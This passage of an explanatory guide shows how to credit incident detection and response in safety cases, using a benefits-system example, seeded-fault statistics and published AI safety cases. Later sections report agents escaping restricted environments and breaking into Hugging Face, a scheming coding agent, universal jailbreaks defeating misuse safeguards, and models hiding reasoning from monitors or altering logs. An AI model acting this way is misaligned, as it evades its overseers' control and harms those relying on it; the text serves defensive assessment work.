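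If the monitor detects only 19 of the 20, the tests support coverage of only 78%, and the expected harm rises to 481 refusals. To support 90% coverage despite one miss, the operator would need 46 tests instead of 29.

The operator may object that 86% is unfair to a monitor that has never missed, but a best guess would be a poor basis for credit because claimants bear the cost if it is too high. For someone who starts with no opinion about the monitor, a common best guess is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which gives 21 ÷ 22, or 95%. That figure is reasonable for choosing between two monitors. Switching to another formula doesn't solve the problem either. Tian, Lewis-Beck and Niemi (2022) warn in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* that common ways of calculating an interval can disagree substantially when failures are few. The simplest textbook formula would give 20 out of 20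 a margin of error of zero.

The bound also holds only if the tests represent real faults, so it does not cover kinds of fault the testers left out. The tests must be independent too. Running five different faults four times each produces 20 results, but if the monitor always reacts to the same fault in the same way, only five of them are independent. Five clean tests support coverage of 55%, and the expected harm is then 983 refusals.

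Finally, the operator has to report every round of tests. A monitor with 86% coverage has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 20 tests in a round. An operator that ran 20 rounds would have a 64% chance of at least one perfect round, and could show the assessor only that one.

Testing the whole chain, from onset to containment, can also support more credit with fewer trials than testing detection and response separately. If 20 detection tests and 20 separate response drills all succeed, each set supports 86%, but together they support only 74% for the whole chain. Twenty successful tests of the whole chain support 86%.

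### Why recorded delays look too short

An operator could estimate its detection delay from past incidents, but its records leave out incidents that nobody has detected yet. Those tend to be the ones that take longer to detect, so the average delay in the records is shorter than the true average.

Suppose two incidents begin in the middle of every month. One takes 1 month to detect and the other takes 10, so the true average delay is 5.5 months. By the end of the first year, the operator has detected 11 of the quick incidents and only 2 of the slow ones. Its records contain these 13 incidents, with an average delay of 2.4 months, and the 11 incidents not yet detected are missing.

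An assessor can correct for this by looking only at incidents that began long enough ago. In this example, the operator has detected all four incidents that began in the first two months, and their average delay is the correct 5.5 months. The correction discards nine of the 13 records, which is a serious loss when there are so few. It also cannot reveal an incident that takes two years to detect.

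Public records have a similar gap. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. The paper corrects for such delays with *nowcasting*, a method from epidemiology that uses past reporting delays to estimate how many recent events are still to be reported. If people usually report a quarter of incidents within a month, four reports of incidents from last month suggest that about 16 took place. An assessor should not use the 170 days as a detection delay, because they run from the event to the report, and someone may have recognised the incident months before anyone reported it.

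In the benefits example, the monthly audit limits the problem. If the audit finds every fault the monitor misses, no fault goes unrecorded for much longer than a month.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody found

Without a reliable audit, an assessor can compare two sources that find incidents separately. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

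Suppose twelve benefits agencies run similar systems without audits and pool a year of records. Their monitors found 12 faulty updates, claimants' reports revealed 8, and 4 were on both lists, making 16 known faults in total. The monitors found 75% of these (12 of 16), but that figure may overstate their coverage because the 16 exclude any faults that neither source found.

The claimants' reports offer a fairer check. Of the 8 faults that claimants reported, the monitors found 4, or half. If the monitors also found half of all faults, their 12 detections imply 24 faults:

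Estimated total = 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24

Eight faults therefore went unnoticed, so coverage is 50%, not 75%. Using 50% in the benefits calculation would raise the expected harm from 554 to 1,089 refusals per fault.

The estimate is rough because it is based on 4 detections out of 8. The 95% interval for coverage runs from 16% to 84%, so the data do not rule out 75%, but the operator has not shown that coverage is that high.

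The method also assumes that a fault the monitors find is neither more nor less likely than any other to appear in the claimants' reports. Several things could break that assumption:

| What links the two sources | Corrected calculation | Monitor coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24 | 50% |
| After an alert, the agencies wrote to claimants, and the letters prompted two of the four shared reports | 12 × 6 ÷ 2 = 36 | 33% |
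| Staff fixed two faults so quickly that claimants who would have reported them never noticed | 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 | 60% |
| Another 16 faults left no sign that either source could detect | 24 + 16 = 40 | 30% |

The fourth case is the most worrying because an assessor could not detect it from the two lists. Obvious faults tend to appear in both lists and obscure ones in neither, so the method will usually overestimate coverage. An assessor should treat 50% as optimistic unless there is evidence that faults in one list are less likely to appear in the other. It helps to choose sources that work differently, such as a monitor that counts refusals and an advice charity that talks to claimants.

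### How far testing can go

Some safety requirements are so strict that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system meets them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic account. Its best-known example is the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation.

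They show that if software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer brings no other knowledge, the probability that it runs for a further time t is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so software that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. For an even chance of a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

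Finding and fixing faults has limits too. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that show up often, and the remaining ones take longer to appear. When the benefits operator repairs its monitor after each miss, it should likewise expect to close common gaps faster than rare ones. Because a repair may also introduce a new fault, tests run before it are weaker evidence about the repaired monitor.

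Self-driving cars show how large the shortage of data can be outside aviation. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that they would have to drive 275 million miles to establish with 95% confidence that they kill people less often than human drivers do. Waymo, a leading developer, claimed to have driven about 20 million at the time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their follow-up *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though people often cite them for one. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Faster computers allow far more simulated testing than in 1993, but other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment reliably detects failures.

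The benefits system has a much easier target than an aircraft. If the operator tolerates missed payments from a faulty update only once in 20 years, and faults occur twice a year, the monitor and staff may fail on at most 2.5% of faults. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 119 tests, each running from onset to containment, with no failures. If no person had to respond, software could run these tests on a copy of the system in a few days. If staff had to respond, the operator would need more than two unannounced drills a week for a year, and the staff would soon learn to expect them. An automatic hold on refusals would therefore help partly because the operator could test it often enough to justify the credit.

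### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows more than the test results, for example from reviewing the monitor's design. *Bayesian inference* combines such prior beliefs with new evidence, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the beliefs, which few experts can honestly supply. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them.

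The founding paper, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), grew out of a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. The reactor's computerised protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree whether the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review found that once in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it.

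Some of the argument seems to have been that anyone fairly confident of one in 10,000 could treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when that is justified. If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, the worst case is that it equals y if the assessor is right and is 1 if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most:

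y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

An assessor who is 90% confident that the benefits monitor misses no more than 5% of faults must therefore allow for a 14.5% chance of missing the next one. Most of that comes from the 10% doubt. A clean run of tests reduces it quickly, because a monitor that always failed could not have passed:

| Confidence, before testing, that the monitor misses at most 5% of faults | Worst-case chance of missing the next fault, before testing | The same chance after 20 clean tests |
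|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| 99% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

With a 5.2% chance of a miss, the expected harm is 129 refusals per fault, compared with 316 from the tests alone. The 316 is calculated from a value that the true miss rate is unlikely to exceed, and the 129 from the probability of missing the next fault, averaged over the assessor's remaining uncertainty about the miss rate. An assessor should choose between them before seeing the results, because otherwise the operator will press for the lower one.

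The prior confidence also needs evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. In the benefits example, strong prior confidence could come from the rule that holds refusals after 100 in an hour, but not from a monitor that uses AI to judge individual decisions.

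The method never gives a lower chance of a miss than the assessor believed possible at the start. In the table, no number of clean tests could bring that chance below 5%. To claim 1%, the assessor would have to state some confidence in a figure below 1%, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extremes. They suggest experts may find it easier to judge the chance that a very simple system has no faults. If the assessor assigns even a small probability to that, enough clean tests can lower the estimate further.

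The worst case also changes with the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate it for the chance that software handles every demand in a future series. An assessor who moves from a claim about the next fault to one about the next 20 has to redo the calculation with a different pessimistic distribution.

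They also report that small departures from independence between tests can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when the prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, more clean runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence, because the most cautious reading is that the software is not quite good enough. An operator in that position needs more varied tests or better evidence about the design, since repeating the same tests will not help.

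### Borrowed data and expert judgement

Suppose the previous version of the benefits monitor detected 100 out of 100 seeded faults, and the new version has detected 20 out of 20. How much the old tests are worth makes a large difference:

| Treatment of the 100 old tests | Coverage supported | Expected extra refusals per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 86% | 316 |
| Count four old tests as one new test | 94% | 156 |
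| Count them in full | 98% | 71 |

Nobody can calculate exactly how much weight to give the record of earlier, similar products. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and that a new product may differ in some important way that nobody has seen before. Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than people expect. If a development team's last five monitors all met their targets, and the assessor started with no opinion about the team, the chance that the sixth will meet its target is 6 in 7.

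The regulators' paper gives an example of how evidence borrowed from another setting can mislead. An operator might take an AI camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building and install it in a room with safety equipment. The system's training data may not cover conditions in the new room, even though the task sounds identical.

Old data are more useful when the operator knows what changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes methods for using evidence from before a change to assess the system after it, if there is reason to believe that the change was an improvement. If the new benefits monitor keeps every check of the old one and adds another, the assessor can defensibly give the old tests substantial weight. If the operator has replaced the AI model inside the monitor, the assessor should ignore the old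 tests until new ones show similar results.

Data from other industries are safest to use for parts of the system that have little to do with AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how nuclear analysts take failure probabilities from historical data, component tests and expert judgement. A benefits operator could borrow a figure for how often servers fail, or the usual 10% failure rate for a trained person responding to an alarm. But the operator cannot use another industry's data to find the share of faulty benefits updates that this monitor will miss.

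Public databases of AI incidents are not a substitute either. Abraham and colleagues explain that the number of reports depends on how often harm occurs per use, how many people use the systems and how likely people are to report the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used one database to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were individual cases, so nearly all of the increase came from entries that covered many conversations. Such counts give a minimum for the harm, and they may change because reporting has changed.

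When there are no usable data, Mengesha and colleagues ask experts for a plausible range, but give no estimate if that range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree. An assessor could apply the same rule to detection credit. If experts think an attacker might disable the benefits monitor anywhere from once a century to five times a year, the range is 500-fold, and the assessor should give no credit for detecting such attacks. The assessor can also check the experts' judgment by asking them to predict, before a seeded-fault test, which faults the monitor will miss.

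### Deciding how much credit to allow

An assessor with little data can proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the level of harm that the assessment tolerates and the result that would earn the credit.
2. Put a cautious bound on each of the three unknowns.
3. Calculate the harm with those bounds, then change the assumptions one at a time to see whether the decision changes.
4. Allow only the credit that survives, and withhold it where no bound is possible.
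5. Limit how much harm the system can do while the evidence grows.
6. State which results would justify more credit.

Suppose the benefits operator has its 20 clean tests, each running from onset to containment. The assessor can accept a 6.8-fold reduction in expected harm per fault for the kinds of fault that the operator tested. But with two faults a year and up to 13.9% of them getting through, people could miss payments about once in four years. That exceeds the limit of once in 20 years, so the assessor should not give any approval that depends on meeting the limit.

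Changing the assumptions makes the gap wider. If faults really occur 4.6 times a year, the operator would need 273 clean tests to meet the limit, instead of 119. The assessor should therefore ask for better records of past updates as well as more tests of the monitor. (Using a 95% bound for both quantities leaves at least 90% confidence in the combination.)

Sizewell B suggests checking next whether other safeguards can provide more of the protection. Another option is to run the system on a smaller scale. If it decided only a tenth of the claims, a faulty update would add 0.6 wrongful refusals an hour, and the time to harm would rise from 5 hours to 50. Staff could also check all of the roughly 150 refusals a day. They would normally find about 7 wrongful ones, and about 22 after a day with the fault. The fault would cause about 14 extra wrongful refusals if staff caught it after one day,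 and about 29 if they caught it after two, just under the tolerated 30. Claimants would then have some protection even if the monitor detected nothing.

The daily check is essential to this arrangement. Srivastava allows restricted operation while evidence is incomplete, but warns that exposing a smaller percentage of people does not protect those who are still exposed. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the operator also needs a proven control that prevents the harm from reaching them.

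*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a more formal version for self-driving cars, called *confidence bootstrapping*. Each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period ahead, and safe operation improves the estimate for later stages. This suits cars, which gather evidence with every mile. The benefits system would have only two faulty updates a year, however many claims it decided, so collecting 29 real faults would take more than 14 years. Most of the new evidence would have to come from seeded faults.

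Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems may start with a less strict requirement, but describe this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. The assessor can calculate that a tenth of claimants would face a certain risk for six months, but the people accountable for the benefits service should decide whether to expose them to it.

They should also agree in advance what would end the restriction:

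| New evidence | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| 29 clean tests from onset to containment, with faults chosen by an independent team | A 9.5-fold reduction in expected harm, with the daily check still in place |
| 59 clean tests of the same kind | A tenfold reduction if the usual cap on human responses applies, or 17-fold if the hold on refusals is automatic |
| 119 clean tests, and records showing no more than two faults a year | Deciding all claims under the once-in-20-years limit, with the monthly audit |
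| Any miss | No increase until the operator has found the cause and tested the repaired monitor with new faults |

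## Writing the credit into a safety case and keeping it valid

Suppose the benefits operator has its 20 clean tests, each seeded at a random hour and run from onset to containment. It now has to explain what they prove in a form others can check, and say which later changes would make them out of date. In a safety case, it does this by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence.

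### The argument for the benefits system

The top claim should state the credit, the kind of incident and the conditions. The operator would like to claim that a faulty update makes people miss payments no more than once in 20 years. Twenty clean tests are too few for that, but they do support a narrower claim:

> When an update wrongly refuses claimants of all kinds, the monitor and the staff have at least an 86% chance of containing the fault before anyone misses a payment.

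Each subclaim needs its own evidence, and the operator should write down what could defeat it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm: a fault takes about 5 hours to produce 30 extra refusals | Known bad updates, run on a copy of the system | A worse update adds 12 an hour and takes 2.5 hours | Supported for 6 an hour |
| Coverage: the monitor detects at least 86% of faulty updates | 20 detected out of 20 | None of the 20 affected only one small group | Supported for faults that affect everyone, unsupported for small groups |
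| Delay: detection takes 2 hours on average | Times recorded in the 20 tests | The operator raises the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms | Supported at the tested threshold |
| Response: staff contain a detected fault in about an hour, day or night | The same 20 tests | One of the six on-call analysts took part in none of them | Supported for the other five |
| Independence: a faulty update does not also disable the monitor | None | The system and the monitor read the same claim records | Unsupported |
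| Backstop: the monthly audit finds whatever the monitor misses | Audit records | The operator cuts the audit to save money | Supported while the audit stays monthly |

Testing independence could change the result substantially. If one faulty update in ten also cut off the monitor's data, the supported share would fall from 86% to 77%, and the expected harm would rise from 316 to 500 extra refusals per fault. Until the operator has done this test, it should limit the top claim to updates that leave the monitor's data intact.

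The safety case still has to list the faults that the narrower claim leaves out, such as updates that affect one small group or stop the monitor from detecting faults, and assume that they last until the monthly audit. Otherwise a manager could read "86%" and think that it covered every fault.

The operator also has to explain why these subclaims are enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, do this for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write its product code. Part of RobotCorp's argument relies on four properties of its code checks: they cover every change, they fail independently, they examine changes in combination, and a response follows detection. Barrett and colleagues say these are enough only if each property reaches its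 target and no two fail for the same reason. In the benefits example, a server overload that delayed both the alerts and the stop command would break the second condition.

RobotCorp's first draft assumed that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI agent. Barrett and colleagues withdrew this assumption because it included no quantity, so no measurement could prove it wrong. They replaced it with a claim that the checks catch at least a fraction E of deliberately harmful changes, at a false-alarm rate the developers can accept. E has no value yet, but testers could measure it. The benefits operator should likewise replace "staff are vigilant" with a claim about how soon the duty analyst opens an alert.

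A reviewer should also check that the numbers add up. RobotCorp's target is a probability below 1 in 10,000 that three months' use of the agent leads to unacceptable harm. Barrett and colleagues allow 1 in 40,000, a quarter of this, for *scheming*, in which the agent covertly pursues aims of its own. But they assign the whole 1 in 40,000 to harm through product code, which leaves nothing for harm that a scheming agent could do to RobotCorp's own systems. They say that they have not yet divided the allowance between the two kinds of harm, and they list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 as an open defeater.

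### A one-month deadline for correcting safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case that depends heavily on response time. A hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Refusal training, filters and account bans make such help slow and difficult to get. The developer claims that these safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, T.

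To support this, the developer pays a *red team*, people who try to evade the safeguards, and records how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. A model adds this time to the time that a novice's project would take anyway, then calculates the risk:

Yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the risk the assistant adds. Better safeguards lower p(t) because novices spend part of their time evading them.

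Safeguards that hold before release may fail afterwards, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. The red team therefore keeps working, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by repairing the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is soon enough by simulating a sudden failure:

1. Novices begin their attempts on randomly chosen dates.
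2. On a chosen day, a *universal jailbreak* appears, a method that gets the assistant to answer any question as if it had no safeguards.
3. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep the chance of success they have reached, then progress as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant.
4. The simulation records the yearly risk on each day and combines many runs.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk rises after the jailbreak and eventually levels off. It passes T three months after the jailbreak appears, so they conclude that one month is short enough.

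The three-month period starts when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month period starts when the developer identifies the risk. The developer therefore has up to two months to detect the jailbreak, but the safety case includes no measured detection delay. The starting point of the one-month period also varies. In the outline, it starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which would be too late. A footnote describes the month as the time to both notice and reduce the risk. An operator who borrows the argument has to use one starting point throughout.

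The evidence that the developer will respond within a month is its own policy of doing so. The policy shows the developer's intention, but not that it can repair a safeguard that quickly. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before deployment, and timed drills would be much better evidence than the policy.

The simulation makes three assumptions. First, if the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like one that never had any. Second, how fast a novice progresses depends only on the chance of success so far and on the assistant in use. Third, the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. The third assumption looks the weakest, since news of a jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

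How much this could matter can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the risk starts at 40% of T and rises by 20 percentage points a month after the jailbreak, so it reaches T in three months. If new attempts made it rise twice as fast, it would reach T in six weeks, and the developer would have only two weeks to detect the jailbreak. If the risk had started at 80% of T, even the slower rise would reach T in one month, leaving no time for detection.

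Neither published figure is suitable for reuse. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from example settings in what they describe as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The printed pseudo-code also appears to count progress made before the jailbreak twice, so a novice with a 2% chance of success would jump to 4% on the day the jailbreak appeared. If the actual simulation does the same, it overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

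The pseudo-code also leaves out what happens once the developer makes the correction. A novice who has already obtained dangerous instructions keeps them after losing access, so some of the harm could come after the developer's month is over. An assessor would need to include that harm.

The argument works only for slow harms, because an attempt in this model takes more than two weeks by definition. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such harms as an open question. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were inside its systems for about two and a half days. For harm that fast, a developer needs safeguards that block the action, or an automatic stop.

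### Three objections about timing

RobotCorp claims that once it confirms scheming, it will suspend the agent and withdraw the agent's code. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing defeaters against this claim and answer each.

The agent's code could do harm before anyone responds, so RobotCorp holds every change until it has passed the checks. A slow reviewer then delays the code instead of letting it through. This works well for any harmful change that the checks recognise. It is much weaker against an attack spread over several changes that look harmless separately, because the earlier changes may already be in the product when a later one reveals the attack.

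For these cases, RobotCorp would quarantine everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version. But if the same checks passed an earlier part of the attack, that version also contains harmful code, which the quarantine would leave in place. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that merged code stays in the product until the quarantine. They propose triggering a real alarm, timing the suspension and checking whether the quarantine catches everything. The test should include at least one attack that began before the last verified version.

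The second defeater is that the agent may change during the three months the claim covers. RobotCorp ties the claim to the model version, the agent's permissions and its *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not add it to the product until the checks have passed new tests. This is better than a fixed three-month approval because a change immediately limits what the agent can do.

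Retesting after a change works only if RobotCorp learns of the change. If a supplier updated the model without telling its customers, nothing would trigger the new tests. The agent and its users can also change without a new version number. Barrett and colleagues list accumulated memory as a possible source of new abilities, and note that employees may behave differently after using the agent for a while. RobotCorp would therefore need to retest periodically as well as after known changes.

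Suspending the agent also does nothing about faulty code in robots that customers already own. Barrett and colleagues largely concede this objection. RobotCorp would audit every shipped version that contains the agent's work and recall products if necessary, and physical limits on the robots should prevent some of the harm in the meantime. The rest of the harm stays in the safety case as a remaining risk.

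That is honest, but it leaves the exposure time unknown. The incident is not contained until RobotCorp has fixed or withdrawn the last affected robot, which could take months. The physical limits do not cover every harm either. RobotCorp counts a loss of more than $10 million as unacceptable, and a robot could damage a customer's goods while moving slowly enough not to injure anyone. The benefits operator has a similar problem, because claimants whom the system refused before staff restored the earlier version still go without money until someone finds and corrects their cases.

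RobotCorp has not yet gathered the evidence for any of these answers, so Barrett and colleagues use the case to decide whether to fund more safety work, not to argue that the agent is safe to deploy. The benefits operator could do the same with its unsupported subclaims by asking for money to test independence before it asks for approval.

### When the evidence goes out of date

Tying evidence to a configuration is awkward for the benefits operator, because faulty updates are exactly what its monitor is for. If every update to the system voided the tests, the operator would have no credit whenever it needed some. The safety case should instead define the routine updates that the tests cover, such as adjustments to the existing rules, and list the changes that need new evidence:

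| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI model decides the claims | Coverage and delay | Decide a tenth of claims, with daily checks, until 20 new tests succeed |
| Staff raise the alarm threshold | Coverage and delay | Repeat the tests at the new threshold |
| The service adds a claim form | Coverage and independence | Seed faults that misread the form |
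| Two of the six analysts leave | Response | Drill their replacements before they work a shift alone |
| The service has fewer staff to correct refusals | Time to harm | Recalculate the tolerated 30 |
| The audit becomes quarterly | Harm from missed faults | Raise the expected harm from 316 refusals per fault to 917, and reconsider the approval |

Some changes go unrecorded. A colleague changes a password, for example, and the night analyst can no longer stop the system. An expiry date limits how long such a problem can go on undermining the credit. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something silently disables the monitor or the response. The evidence then loses value as follows:

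| Time since the tests | Chance that the safeguard still works | Expected extra refusals per fault | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 316 | 6.8-fold |
| 3 months | 91% | 477 | 4.5-fold |
| 12 months | 69% | 881 | 2.5-fold |

The 3% is invented, and few operators will know their own figure. Seeding one fault every month makes the figure matter less, because the next test will reveal a safeguard that has stopped working completely. Monthly tests are less likely to reveal a partial decline. If coverage had fallen to 50%, the monitor would still have a 1 in 8 chance of passing three tests in a row. The operator should therefore still repeat the full set of tests when the evidence expires.

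Operators can also check ordinary use for problems their detection missed. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automatic screen for further review. Each problem found in that sample suggests about 20 among everything that passed. Finding none would not show that the screen missed nothing, because if it had missed 58 problems, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them fell in the sample. OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip the screen and go straight to closer review.

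When a test fails, the operator should ask whether the failure was bad luck or showed that an assumption was false. If the monitor missed the 21st seeded fault after detecting the first 20, the supported coverage would fall from 86% to 79%. The assessor could lower the credit accordingly while the operator looked for the cause. But if the test failed because nobody on the night shift had access to the off switch, the response subclaim would be false at night. The assessor should immediately withdraw the credit for those hours and restore it only after a successful retest.

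Without any credit, the expected harm returns to 2,160 extra refusals per fault. The operator should agree in advance what it will do when that happens, such as going back to a tenth of claims with daily checks. Without a plan, its managers will be under pressure to explain the failure away.

OpenAI faced such decisions after the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused research in which models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and extended the monitoring rules to all use of Astra with tools. So a new assessment of a model can also justify revising its safeguards. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost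 of the activity it covers. An operator might later reduce monitoring to save money, so the safety case should make the level of monitoring a condition of the credit.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the attack with the expanded monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment. In September, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results, which come from OpenAI, are encouraging about detection, but neither includes the time to containment.

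An incident that the monitor catches can also reveal that another safeguard failed. The September escape showed that the barrier between the model and the internet had a gap. A safety case that relied on that barrier would need revising, however quickly the monitor detected the escape.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026. The company describes it in *Research and releases* as initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

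The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the guidelines' recommendations for monitoring. Developers should run live monitoring with high *recall* (detection coverage). Urgent alerts should page someone on call and automatically pause the training run before it leads to harm. Developers should also store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

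The automatic pause improves on the August plan, under which OpenAI expected people to pause the activity. But a false alarm also stops a run, so a developer who follows the guidelines should state the false-alarm rate along with the recall. Without the unalterable records, an agent that can edit its own logs could hide when the incident began, and investigators would underestimate the detection delay.

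The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would lose coverage even though the monitor was unchanged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. An assessor should look for a recent result of this kind whenever a credited monitor reads a model's reasoning.

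OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines don't cover deployment; they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to the next stage. It also said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. An outside assessor would still need to see the evidence for a particular model before crediting its detection.

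In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. Counting these attempts would also help with detection credit, because blocked attempts show which kinds of misbehaviour the monitor detects, even when no harm occurs.

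### Do these cases follow established practice?

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI depart from established safety practice, and name the case by Clymer and colleagues as an early example. They also give as an example *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes that developers use such cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The method's proponents say it is at an early stage.

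Safety engineers usually list the hazards and the ways they could lead to harm, then show that the controls on each are sufficient. Barrett and colleagues found a departure from this practice when they reused an argument from Google DeepMind. The argument was that a model cannot cause severe harm by scheming unless it is both very stealthy and aware of its situation, but nobody had shown that every route to harm requires both. An operator who starts from a safeguard instead of the hazards can miss whatever the safeguard was not designed for. For example, an operator who starts from the benefits monitor would not think of claimants who lose money because a correct letter confused them.

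In fairness, Clymer and colleagues present their case as one possible approach and warn that its results would be highly uncertain. They also make some deliberately cautious choices, such as letting the red team attempt the easiest requests first. The criticism applies more strongly to their evidence, because several subclaims rest on expert assessment alone and the response deadline rests on a promise. An operator claiming detection credit can usually get better evidence, because it can seed faults and time drills without waiting for a disaster.

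### A reviewer's checklist

People can produce a well-written safety case without understanding the system it covers, especially if an AI drafted it. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain, predict and challenge what the case contains, though they have not yet tried these tests in practice. For example, a reviewer could ask the manager of the benefits service what would happen if the monitor lost its data at 3 a.m., then run that drill and compare the result with the manager's answer.

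The rest of the review can follow these questions:

| Question | When to refuse or reduce the credit |
|---|---|
| Did the operator list the harms before choosing the monitor? | Some harms have no signal that anyone collects |
| Could the operator remove the hazard instead? | A test before release would catch the same faults, and the operator has not tried one |
| Does every clock have a stated start and end? | The response clock starts when someone recognises the problem, but nobody has measured the delay before that |
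| Does exposure time stay below time to harm in bad cases as well as on average? | The case contains only averages |
| Does coverage come from tests of each kind of fault? | One overall rate includes kinds that nobody tested |
| Has the operator reported every round of tests, including failures? | The file contains only the successful round |
| Did real staff respond in unannounced drills at all hours? | The evidence is a policy, a target or an interview |
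| Could one cause disable both the system and the monitor? | They share data, a model or an account, and nobody has tested both failing together |
| Does the arithmetic add up? | Two safeguards claim the same reduction, or the separate risks exceed the total allowed |
| Does the case list its open defeaters? | There are none, or each has an answer but no evidence |
| What happens to harm already in progress when the system stops? | Letters, scheduled jobs or shipped products continue to do damage |
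| Which changes require new tests, and when does the evidence expire? | Approval has no end date or covers any future version |
| Who can withdraw the credit, and what happens then? | Nobody has that authority, or the service has no safer way to operate |
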